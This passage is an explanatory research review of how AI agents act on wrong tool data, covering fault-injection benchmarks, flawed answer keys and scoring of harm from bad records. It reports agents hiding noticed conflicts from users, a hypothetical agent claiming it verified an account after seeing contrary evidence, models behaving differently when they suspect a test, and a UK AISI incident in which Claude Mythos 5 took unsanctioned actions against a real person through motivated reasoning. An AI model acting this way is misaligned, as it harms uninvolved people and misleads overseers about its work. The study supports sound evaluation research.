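*Adoption* means that the agent's final answer uses the wrong value. Yang and colleagues count it only in runs where the agent received that value. High adoption isn't always a fault, since people give a model a search tool to supply what it doesn't know. Yang and colleagues therefore also report an *override rate*, which is adoption on the questions the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries.

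| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption, plausible error | Override, plausible error | Adoption, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (different question), 36.9% (invented name or value) |
| Summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% |

Agents accepted invented names and values about three times as often as they accepted real answers to a different question, many of which were the wrong type. A false match in the county's files would always be the right type, because it would be a real tenant's payment or a real court order. The 68% for plausible errors is therefore the closest of these figures to the effect a wrong link might have, although web search is a different kind of lookup.

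No model resisted errors from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted 5% of the plausible code errors but 68% of the plausible search errors. The four GPT models in the main test solved between 85% and 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, but they gave up between 49% and 60% of those correct answers when the tool returned a wrong one.

Deferring to a search engine is often right, since it may have results about an election held after the model's training. The agents also had only their own memory as evidence against the false answer, because the researchers had removed the true one from the search results. But the override rate stayed above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models correctly identified the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to the monkey Albert II after a search.

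The defence is weaker for arithmetic, since the model could have checked the result itself, but the prompt told it to use the tool, which may have discouraged checking. In a separate comparison, six models adopted the wrong numbers 40.2% of the time when they came from the tool and 1.8% of the time when the user supplied them in a message. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool to call.

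Among more realistic tasks, adoption was lower than in the main tests on search questions that require multi-step reasoning (58.9%) and on arithmetic word problems (21.5%). But adoption was 94.7% when agents answered questions about a long document using a second model's report in which the researchers had changed one decisive sentence. On problems that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, accuracy fell from above 98% with correct tools to between 20% and 26% when both tools were wrong.

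Most of the 14 models are small or cheap versions, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search test, using 90 of the questions, on four larger models.

| Model | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models did better than the average of the 14, but they still accepted about half of the false answers. Each question had only one run with the tool and one without, so the figures are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%.

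### Doubts that never reach the user

An agent that adopts a wrong value may have noticed the problem. Yang and colleagues searched the reasoning of two Qwen models, which is available in full, in the code runs where the model had adopted a plausible error. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of 355 such runs and stated the correct value in 259, but none of its final answers warned the user. The larger model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 166 of 173 runs, and its final answer warned the user in 12.

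Some of these conflicts concerned only rounding or formatting, so the share of runs where a model mentioned a conflict overstates how often it suspected an error. Stating the correct value is stronger evidence of suspicion, and both models did so in well over half of the runs. The researchers had only summaries of the GPT and Gemini models' reasoning, and the correct value appeared much less often in those.

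Across search and code, 4.2% of answers containing a wrong value included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of its search answers, the share was 1.5%. The call workers in Allegheny County seem to have acted on their doubts when a risk score was too low, but these agents mostly left theirs out of their answers, so an official who read only the answer would have no reason to check it.

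Signs of an error also appear in the models' internal activity. Yang and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on three models just after each received the code tool's output. The probe distinguished correct outputs from altered ones with an AUC of at least 0.993. Shifting the models' activity in the direction the probe data suggested reduced adoption of altered outputs, but a strong shift also made the models less accurate when the tool was right.

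### What prompts and reliability labels change

Extra instructions only modestly reduce how often models adopt wrong data. Yang and colleagues tried three on six models, telling them to compare each result with what they already knew, to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, or to report conflicts to the user.

| Instruction | Search: adoption | Summaries: adoption | Code: adoption | Search: accuracy with correct results |
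|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

The instruction to compare worked best for search and summaries, but it also made models reject some correct results. The instruction to verify caused almost no such rejections, but agents that followed it still adopted 70% of the false search answers, partly because a second search returned the same false answer.

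An agent may make little use of the match weights that linkage specialists advise offices to pass on. Yang and colleagues attached a reliability score to the altered search results and told the six models to consider it. The models adopted the results 71.5% of the time when the score was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. Word labels made slightly more difference, with adoption at 70.3% for "Low" and 74.9% for "High". An office that wants doubtful links to count for less would do better to remove them or send them to a person than to label them.

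Further training didn't solve the problem either. The best result came from showing models pairs of answers to the same false search result and rewarding the answer that didn't rely on it. That lowered one model's rate of adopting false results by 4.7 points, but also lowered its accuracy on correct results by 1.7 points.

### Agents that choose the wrong record

In the cases so far, the tool returned wrong data and the agent relied on it. An agent can also make an error with correct data by picking or creating the wrong record.

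*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 23 real business programs, which they used through a web browser. One task was to enter a company, Arcturus Digital, as a customer in an accounting program and record its invoices and payments. The task also named a contact at the company, Elena Vasquez. Claude Opus 4.6 typed both names into the form, and the program created a personal customer called Elena Vasquez. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to her account.

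Later the agent opened a balance report, saw "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected 55,000 dollars, and took this as confirmation. The report drew on the same wrong record, so it was bound to match it, just as a shared identity table makes a wrong prediction match a wrong outcome. The agent lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of the mistake, although the check on the customer's name was worth only one. Six of the nine models listed for this task failed to create the right customer.

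This is a single case, and a bookkeeper who read the label would probably have understood it. Across the whole test, agents most often failed by never creating the required record. The strongest model fully completed fewer than 4% of the tasks. But invoices filed under the wrong customer are harder to notice than a missing customer, because they look finished.

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested the choice between records more directly. They generated a fictional company with 250 customers and simulated its sales, support and planning systems. When a question or a document stated every rule needed for the answer, and the agent could run code, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. They then added eight questions that depend on facts nobody states outright. In three of these, several records seem to hold the answer.

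| Question | Records to choose from | Evidence for the right one | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which amount for a deal is in the forecast? | The same deal in two sales systems, with different amounts | A field on one record names the other system as the authority | 7 of 36 |
| Which engineer has the most open planned work? | An old project and a live one | The old project stopped changing | 0 of 36 |
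| Which renewal offer did a customer sign? | Several rounds of one offer | Only one price was still valid on the day of signing | 1 of 36 |

The 36 runs are three attempts by each of six models in each of two set-ups. Claude Fable 5.1 got the question about the deal right in all six of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra got it right once. Claude Fable 5.1 found the answer when a field pointed to it, but failed every time it had to infer from dates which record was in force.

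On the two hardest questions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made fewer tool calls than on any other question and never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the models read the record that the question seemed to name, found a plausible value and stopped. A county's AI agent could make the same mistake if two tenancies were listed under one name and one of them had ended last year.

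The results come from one fictional company and one question of each kind, and the researchers designed the questions so that the obvious answer is wrong. The results show that strong models can fail at this, but not how often they would fail with ordinary files.

### Language models as record matchers

Language models do much better when they are given two records and asked whether both describe the same person. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) collected 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar sources, mostly labeled from analysts' decisions. The rule-based matcher that had been in production achieved an *F1* score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 91.3%, and the best language models scored between 98% and 99%.

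The rules gave a match score of 0.98 to two different men on a Pakistani list. Both are named Khalid Mehmood and share a country, but they have different identity numbers and different fathers.

The error rates below are calculated from the counts that Smith and colleagues report. Each rate is a share of either the pairs that truly differ or the pairs that truly match.

| Matcher | Different entities linked | Same entity missed |
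|---|---|---|
| Production rules | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

The rules link so many strangers because their operators set a low cut-off and had analysts review the results. Changing the language model shifts errors between missed and false matches, much as changing a cut-off does. An office that upgrades its agent's model may therefore change both error rates without meaning to.

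The F1 scores overstate how well every method works. About 77% of the pairs are true matches, so a program that always answered "same" would have an F1 score of 87%. A third of the pairs are matches that follow automatically from an earlier match.

A county agent that searches the court file for a common name would face the opposite mix. Suppose each search returned one right record and 20 similar ones that belong to other people. At GPT-4o's error rates, only about 56% of the links the agent accepted would be right. The true figure would probably be higher, because most of the wrong records in a real search would be easier to reject than the ones in this test.

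The instructions matter too. In their standard prompt, the researchers told the model to treat two records as the same person unless it found a contradiction, and not to count missing fields as evidence. That suits sanctions lists, where the same person appears under many spellings. But a court file with little more than a name and a birth year rarely contradicts another record, so the same prompt would merge records belonging to many different people.

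### What the tests leave out

Only the test of the fictional company includes models as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and both have since had successors. Those two got up to 18 of 24 runs right, while the other four models got at most 6. Results for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 may therefore overstate how often current agents make errors. However, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, *RITE* and Zhu and colleagues all found that agents handled silent errors worse than visible ones.

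The stakes in these tests were also low. Most agents answered trivia, did arithmetic, summarised papers or served simulated customers, and the agents in the fictional company could only read its records. No agent stopped a real family's benefit or removed a voter from a roll. An agent might check more carefully before such a step, but instructing agents to verify had only a small effect, so there is little reason to count on it.

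The tests also do not show how often tools return wrong data in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the fault rate. In *Bench2Robust*, 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set did worse with faults, by up to 46.7 percentage points, but each call had a 40% chance of a fault. Chen and colleagues describe this as an intentionally severe stress test. Without their limit on faults per task, nearly every task with ten calls would contain a fault at that rate, compared with fewer than one in five at 2% per call.

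How often an agent acts on wrong data is the fault rate multiplied by the adoption rate, and these studies measure only the adoption rate. Suppose the county's agent looks up each of its 10,000 tenants once and adopts 68% of the wrong records it receives. It will act on 136 wrong records if 2% of the lookups return someone else's record, and on about seven if 0.1% do.

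## What does a test with injected errors show?

The studies of AI agents in the previous section used *fault injection*, which means deliberately putting a known error into what a system receives. Suppose the county tests its agent this way. A program changes one tenant's arrears from £2,000 to zero in the reply from the rent system, and the agent decides that she doesn't need a visit. The tester knows that the decision is wrong but can't yet tell why. There are at least five possible reasons:

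- The agent never received the error, and failed for some unrelated reason.
- It received the error, but nothing it could look up would have revealed it.
- It could have looked up the right value and didn't.
- It checked, and the check returned another wrong value.
- It saw the right value and used the wrong one anyway.

An agent that accepts an injected error has clearly misjudged the evidence only if it also saw the right value and ignored it, because a careful person with nothing to check the error against would have accepted it too.

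### The same task with and without the error

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a test built to separate some of these cases. Agents answer questions about small tables of sales, advertising, stock and clinic data. A program runs the agent's tool properly and then changes the result, while the table stays correct. In one task the agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the program reports Store A with the same amount. The amount is plausible because it is real, so the agent can discover the error only by going back to the rows.

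A test with injected errors runs each task twice, once with correct tool results and once with one result corrupted. Tao and Yin gave 118 tasks to a GPT model in three *frameworks*, which are programs that run a model step by step and pass it the tool results.

| Framework | Success with correct results | Success with a corrupted result | Corrupted runs in which the agent received the error | Share of those that adopted it without a check or warning |
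|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 86% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 74% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 86% | 27% |

Success fell by 26 to 39 points when errors were injected. These figures include runs in which the agent never called the tool that would have returned the error. If those runs succeeded as often as runs without injected errors, success among agents that did receive the error fell by about 37 points in LangGraph, 53 in smolagents and 30 in AutoGen. The raw figures understate the differences between the frameworks because agents in smolagents received the error least often but had the largest drop in success when they did.

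The record of who received an error can be wrong too. Tao and Yin audited 3,319 corruptions in their logs and flagged 204. In some of these, their program had changed the wrong number in the reply. In others, it had made a change that didn't matter, such as turning 0 into −0.0.

### Checking and recovering

ToxicBench counts a *check* only if the agent, after receiving the error, makes a new tool call that produces relevant evidence. Writing that a figure "may need verification" doesn't count. *Recovery* also requires the right final answer.

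When the error was a swapped label, as in the store example, agents checked in 21% of the runs that received it and recovered in 21%. When it was an out-of-date description of the data, they checked in 67% and recovered in 65%. These are averages over nine combinations of model and framework. In both cases, agents that checked usually got the answer right, and most failures came from not checking.

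An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to check. Tao and Yin tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks and compared it with running the agent twice.

| Set-up | What the second attempt receives | Success with a corrupted result |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | (none) | 89% |
| Two ordinary attempts | The question only | 100% |
| Second attempt told to verify | The first answer, marked as untrusted | 90% |
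| Second attempt told to verify, with a checklist | The same, plus a list of common errors | 97% |

In every set-up with two attempts, the second answer is final. The ordinary second attempt did best, although nobody told the agent to check anything. The program had corrupted only the first suitable result, so an agent that started again got correct data. Without this comparison, a researcher would have credited the checklist with an eight-point gain that repetition alone can produce. A checking method therefore has to beat an ordinary retry with the same limits on steps and output.

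The 90% score for the instruction to verify is probably too low. On 20 tasks that two people also scored by hand, the automatic scorer accepted 80% of that set-up's answers, while the people accepted all of them. A second attempt still did better than a single one, at 100% against 80%.

The result also depends on the error happening only once, as when a server returns one garbled reply. A false match in the county's master identity table returns the same wrong person on every lookup. To test lasting errors, Tao and Yin corrupted each suitable result with a probability between 25% and 100%, over 1,572 runs. In 101 runs, the agent checked but still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data. In the other 23, at least one check came back unaltered, but the scorer could find the right answer in the results of only one of those runs.

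Constant corruption can make a task unsolvable. A fixed script that goes back to the raw rows recovered the answer in all 119 tasks where a single corruption had changed the conclusion. With constant corruption, it recovered the answer in only 2 of the 11 tasks that involve several tables, so an agent that fails the other nine may not have made a mistake.

A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the evidence by giving an agent either correct or corrupted data for its second attempt at 24 tasks. The first attempt at each task had received only wrong values. The second attempt was right in 95 of 96 runs with correct data and in none with corrupted data, whether the agent started afresh or reviewed its earlier work.

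Every check in ToxicBench returns to the same tables. The test therefore can't show whether an agent would look for a separate source.

### When the truth arrives

An agent may also check whether an action worked only after telling the customer that it did. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated airline. A customer asks to change a reservation, and the tool reports success, but an injected fault has stopped the change. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and then reads the reservation. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first and still makes the same false claim. A scorer who looks only at the claim gives both runs the same mark, although only the second agent had already seen evidence against it.

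*Counterevidence* is information the agent can see that is enough to show a value is wrong. He et al. set five conditions for it. The table adds examples from the county that would fail each condition.

| Condition | What it requires | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative on this fact as the one with the error | An old caseworker's note that disagrees with the court file |
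| Entity | It concerns the same person or thing | The account of another tenant with the same name |
| Scope | It concerns the same state or request | Last year's arrears, when the error is in this month's |
| Independence | The fault did not alter it too | A report that draws on the same wrong account |
| Sufficiency | Together with what the agent already knows, it contradicts the error | A high rent bill, which doesn't show whether the tenant paid |

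It is easy to misjudge whether an agent has seen enough evidence to detect an injected error. In one shop task, the fault changes the version of a product that a customer ordered. The product page lists every version, so the agent can use it to detect the error only after learning which version belongs to the order. A tester who counted every look at the page as counterevidence would blame agents for missing an error they couldn't yet have detected.

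He and colleagues also kept a case only if they could show a legitimate series of steps that would reveal the counterevidence before the agent first used the false value. This excludes tasks that no agent could get right. They built 120 such cases from four kinds of fault and ran five models on them, each only on tasks it could solve without the fault. That gave 1,191 runs with an error.

Two kinds of fault gave the study's clearest cases of agents having the evidence to catch an error, because that evidence came in the same reply as the error. One fault moved a return flight to an earlier date, so that it clashed with the outbound flight in the same reservation. All 149 runs in the main analysis adopted the wrong date. The other fault changed the payment type, and 89 of 150 runs adopted it.

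To detect the airline's false confirmation, the agent had to check the reservation. The table compares when it saw the unchanged reservation with when it first relied on the reported change.

| Model | Runs | Saw it before first use | Saw it only afterwards | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
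| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All models | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that adopted the error | 101 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

Overall, the agent adopted the error in 101 runs (72%). In 44 of these it saw the unchanged reservation at some point, but in 27 of the 44 it had already relied on the false confirmation. The agent saw the reservation in time in 57 runs, and it adopted the error in 17 of them (30%). The 72% measures how far the error spread, and it is higher than the 30% rate at which agents went against evidence they had because it includes runs in which the agent saw the evidence too late or never.

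DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the error in every run, so the adoption rate doesn't distinguish them. V4 Pro never looked at the reservation, while Terra usually did, but too late. An instruction to look before answering might help Terra more than an instruction to be sceptical.

How often agents check the data depends partly on the test. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which the agent saw the correct information in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which it adopted the error rose from 76 to all 115. Results also varied when the same model repeated the same case, with 11 of 89 such combinations changing category between runs.

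The comparison between early and late evidence is descriptive, because nobody assigned the timing at random and a model that looks at the evidence early may also be more careful in other ways. One paired check suggests that the evidence mattered. When He and colleagues altered the reservation record to agree with the false confirmation, adoption rose from 47 of the 56 pairs to all 56.

A scorer who reads only the final message can also miss the damage. Of the 27 runs in which the agent saw the truth too late, 26 no longer endorsed the false claim by the end, so the scorer would count them as recoveries. Of the 17 in which the agent had the evidence beforehand, 14 still endorsed the false claim. If the county's agent cancels a visit and later says in its summary that the tenant is in arrears, the visit stays cancelled unless the agent rebooks it.

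Software often fails to recover this timing from the logs. The best automated method tested found the exact step where the agent first relied on the error in 45 of 88 runs. It also reported adoption in 16 of 30 runs where the agent received the error but did not adopt it.

### How one wrong value spreads through a run

An error can also enter through the agent's own request. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one detail in the first tool call after the agent had written it, for example replacing London with Manchester or one patient's number with another's. The tool then returned accurate data about the wrong thing. The county's agent would likewise get accurate data about the wrong tenant if its query contained another tenant's number.

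Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs on seven older models, with and without a change to the request. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The change turned 286 right answers into wrong ones. In another 47 pairs, only the run with the change was right, which suggests how much two runs of the same task can differ by chance. In the 376 pairs where the changed request ran without an error message, wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This larger effect is less certain because Gurram selected those pairs based on what happened after the change.

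In 157 of the 286 pairs that went wrong, the agent never repeated the request with the right detail. In 135 of those, the error passed from the request through the reply to the answer, which contained values that the correct record doesn't support.

The injected errors seemed to have almost no effect on Gemini-2.0-Flash, whose rate of wrong answers rose from 94.9% to 95.4%. However, the model never executed a tool in 165 of its 175 runs, so there was usually no request to corrupt. In about half of its runs, it made up the result. An earlier version of Gurram's analysis had credited this model with rejecting 95% of the errors.

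That version also split the spread of an error into stages and reported a probability of about 0.62 that the error would pass from one stage to the next. Gurram has withdrawn the figure. The scoring partly used a wrong final answer as proof that the error had reached the middle stage, so it built in the link it was supposed to measure. Comparing paired runs avoids this problem, but Gurram changed only the first call, and longer chains of calls may behave differently.

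### Errors in the answer key

A test also needs a record of the right answers, and that record can be wrong, like the county's file of evictions. Many of the stored answers in Gurram's tasks only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Gurram therefore wrote a program that works out the right answer from the question and the tools. On the same 1,085 pairs, wrong answers rose by 22 points when scored by this program, but by 2.5 points when scored by a panel of three AI judges that saw only the stored descriptions.

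If the judges made the same errors in both sets of runs, the formula from the county's trial gives a sum of about 1.11 for their sensitivity and specificity, only slightly better than the 1 expected from tossing a coin. A simpler scorer that looked for matching words measured a *fall* of 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city still contains many of the expected words.

The stored sequence of correct tool calls contradicted the question the agent had received in 360 of 945 tasks. Using it would have cut the models' measured accuracy without injected errors from 46.8% to 27.5%. Among ToxicBench's 60 numerical tasks, Tao and Yin found seven wrong values and two missing ties in the answer key, as well as two ambiguous questions. Their original scorer had also rejected 64 of 193 answers that human reviewers accepted.

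Paired runs don't remove this problem. If the answer key for a task is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure in both runs, so the pair shows no change. If the key is wrong for a tenth of the tasks, a true fall of 30 points appears as 27.

The best-known recent audits of answer keys concern programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, in which a model writes a fix and automatic tests decide whether it works. Its scores also informed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to track dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 problems that one of its models, o3, didn't solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

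- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of the code and rejected other fixes that worked. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so any fix without a function of that name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the problem didn't ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% error rate applies to problems chosen because a model kept failing them, and amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress. Epoch AI, a research group that runs *SWE-bench Verified*, has described the benchmark's error rate as "relatively low", which can be true of the whole set even if most of the hardest problems are flawed. But Epoch AI now labels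 the benchmark "Flawed" on its page for it.

Models can pass a flawed problem if they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests rejected sound fixes that lacked a parameter the problem statement didn't call for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that parameter from the project's release notes.

The opposite error is to accept bad work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed fixes that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. Passing the tests is not the same as being good enough to use, just as the cost of care was not the same as need in the US patient programme.

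OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, and the company withdrew the recommendation. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks among 731, and human engineers found 249. They disagreed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. These faults are harder to notice because people rarely investigate passing results.

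### How realistic are injected errors?

Tao and Yin state that they haven't tested naturally occurring errors. Injected errors could be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, depending on how the tester makes them.

Changing a single field often makes the error easier to detect, because the fields around it stay correct. If a program changes only a tenant's arrears, her payment history still shows the missed payments. A false match replaces the whole history with another person's, so the fields all agree with each other. The tables in ToxicBench have at most 12 rows, so an agent can reread all the evidence in one call, which is seldom possible with a court file. In a side test on real penguin data, the program altered one copy of a number and left the correct answer elsewhere in the same reply. The agents got all six tasks right, but this is weak evidence of how they would do if the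 correct answer were missing.

Other injected errors, probably including the faults in AgentNoiseBench, are harder than natural ones. A tester can also choose a false value because it changes the decision, whereas many errors in real files don't affect it.

An implausible error, such as a negative rent or a return flight that leaves before the outbound one, may also lead the model to suspect that it is being tested. Recent models often act on such suspicions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) analyses the results that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's reviewers, who could read some of the model's internal activity, scored transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 36% for an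 earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

These were general audits, not tests with corrupted data, so the 43% can't be carried over to such tests. cheema also objects that the report gives almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, not even of the direction. With corrupted data, the effect could go either way. A model that suspects a test may check more carefully than it would at work, and the test will then understate how often it adopts errors. It may also treat an odd figure as part of an exercise and use it as given. A tester could compare an absurd-looking error with an equally harmful one that looks normal, but a difference might mean only that the absurd one is easier to spot.

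Real errors from the county's own files make a better test than invented ones. If the county saves the inputs as they appeared at each decision, every value that staff later corrected is a natural error with a known right answer. The office can give an agent the file as it stood that day, mistakes included, along with the other sources the agent could have consulted then. These errors are more likely to be ones that someone noticed, so agents may do better on them than on the errors still in the files. For harder cases, the office can swap in the complete record of a real tenant with a similar name and birthday, as a false match would have done.

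## When an agent does harm because a record was wrong, how should a safety evaluation score it?

Suppose an energy supplier has two customers called Ruth Cole, one in Mill Road and one in Park Street. Staff didn't know either woman's birthday and entered 1 January for both, so a matching program merged their files. The Ruth Cole in Mill Road asks the supplier's AI agent to close her account. The agent looks her up, finds the merged file and closes the account in Park Street. The Ruth Cole in Park Street loses her heating for a week in winter.

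A safety test that records only harm would mark this run as a failure. The supplier can't tell from that mark whether to repair the matching program, change the agent's instructions or stop using the model.

### Four questions about one closed account

A more useful score answers four questions separately:

1. Was the input wrong?
2. Could the agent have known, from what it could look up before it acted?
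3. Did it check in proportion to how hard the act is to undo?
4. Did it tell anyone about its doubts or its mistake?

The table applies them to five possible runs of the same request.

| Run | Input wrong? | Could it have known? | Did it check enough? | Did it tell anyone? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No, because the merge had deleted the Mill Road address | Yes, it confirmed every detail on file with the caller | Yes, it reported which account it closed | Yes |
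| B | Yes | Yes, the file listed both addresses | No, it closed the first account on the list | No, it wrote only "account closed" | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes, and it noted that Park Street might be someone else's | It saw the conflict and closed the account anyway | No, it wrote that it had verified the account | Yes |
| D | No, the files were separate | Yes | No, it picked the wrong Ruth Cole from a correct list | No | Yes |
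| E | Yes | Yes, as in run B | No, as in run B | No | No, because the Park Street customer had already left |

A pass-or-fail mark gives runs A to D the same score, and it passes run E, which succeeded only by luck. The remedy for run A is better matching. In run B the agent was careless, which a rule about duplicate addresses might prevent. In run C the agent acted against evidence it had already seen and then hid that it had done so, so cleaning the data would remove this one occasion for harm but not the behaviour.

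Real tests have produced lucky passes too. At the UK government's AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each took a harmful final step against someone outside the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0%. When Opus 5.5 held back, its stated reasons were mostly that the step was harmful or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. An easier target might therefore have separated the two models. The researchers treat these reasons as indicative only, since many runs mixed several.

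### Should the score cover the pipeline or the model?

One serious argument is that evaluators should ignore the four questions and count only the harm done by the whole pipeline. The woman in Park Street is cold whichever step failed. The supplier has to decide whether to switch on the agent with the files it has, so a model that would be safe only with perfect files doesn't help. If evaluators excused every harm that began with a bad record, developers and data teams could each blame the other. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), written after a test in July 2026 went wrong, takes this view of AISI's own set-up, holding that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

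The other view is that a model should be judged only on how it used the information it had. Two suppliers could run the same model and measure very different harm rates because one has cleaner files, and a developer could not tell from those rates what to change. Counting harm alone also favours an agent that refuses every request, since it never closes the wrong account.

Counting harms misses run E, and it can rank a careless model on clean files above a careful one on poor files. But judging a model by what it saw rewards it for not looking. In the airline test by He and colleagues, one model never opened the reservation that would have shown its error, so on a strict reading it had no evidence to ignore. The second question therefore has to cover what the agent could have found by taking reasonable steps, and the third has to penalise it for not taking them.

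The supplier needs the pipeline's harm rate to decide whether to use the agent, and the developer needs to know whether the model was at fault to decide what to train. I think an evaluation should report both and never average them, because a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on the other.

### Replaying an incident with the record corrected

After an incident, an evaluator can test whether the wrong record caused the harm by running the moment again. The steps are as follows:

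1. Restore everything the agent had seen just before it acted, including the errors.
2. Resume the task many times with simulated tools, so that nothing real happens, and count how often the agent closes the wrong account.
3. Change one thing, such as separating the two customers' files, and repeat the count.

Step 2 matters because a single run may have been a fluke. Step 3 resembles the stage-by-stage substitution used to find a faulty part of a pipeline, but the evaluator also wants to learn about the agent. Separating the files isn't enough for that, because the agents in runs A, B and C would then probably all close the right account. To tell the agents apart, the evaluator leaves the files merged and adds the correct information, such as a note that the Park Street account belongs to another customer. An agent that had only been misled should then stop. A careless agent may miss the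 note, and an agent intent on finishing the task may read it and carry on.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran a replay of the second kind. In AISI's July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to work inside a simulated network but acted against a software maintainer who had no part in the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as part of the simulation. If that mistake explained its actions, correcting it should have changed them.

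On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the harmful step and added up to 16 facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it directly whether going ahead would harm a real person.

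With about four extra facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that going ahead would do harm and was outside its task, but with all 16 it still went ahead in every sample. When the researchers also added a section explicitly forbidding the step, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples (12%).

Six of the seven models in the replay often went ahead with actions that, when asked, they said would harm real people. The researchers think Opus 5.5 was the exception partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

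For the energy supplier, asking an agent whether it would close a stranger's account is a poor substitute for watching what it does with a merged file. Correcting the agent's belief doesn't always correct what it does, so the replay has to measure the action.

### Was the agent's mistake reasonable?

The AISI team also asked whether Mythos 5 could reasonably have concluded that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid and counted them in the models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file.

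As with match weights, an observation that is equally likely under both explanations is not evidence for either, however many times the agent repeats it. Suppose the supplier's agent reasons that the two Ruth Coles are one person because both accounts are paid by direct debit. If nearly all customers pay that way, this is almost no evidence that the accounts belong to the same person.

All the invalid justifications the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning* and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They call the evidence for this motive fairly indirect because they had no access to the training process.

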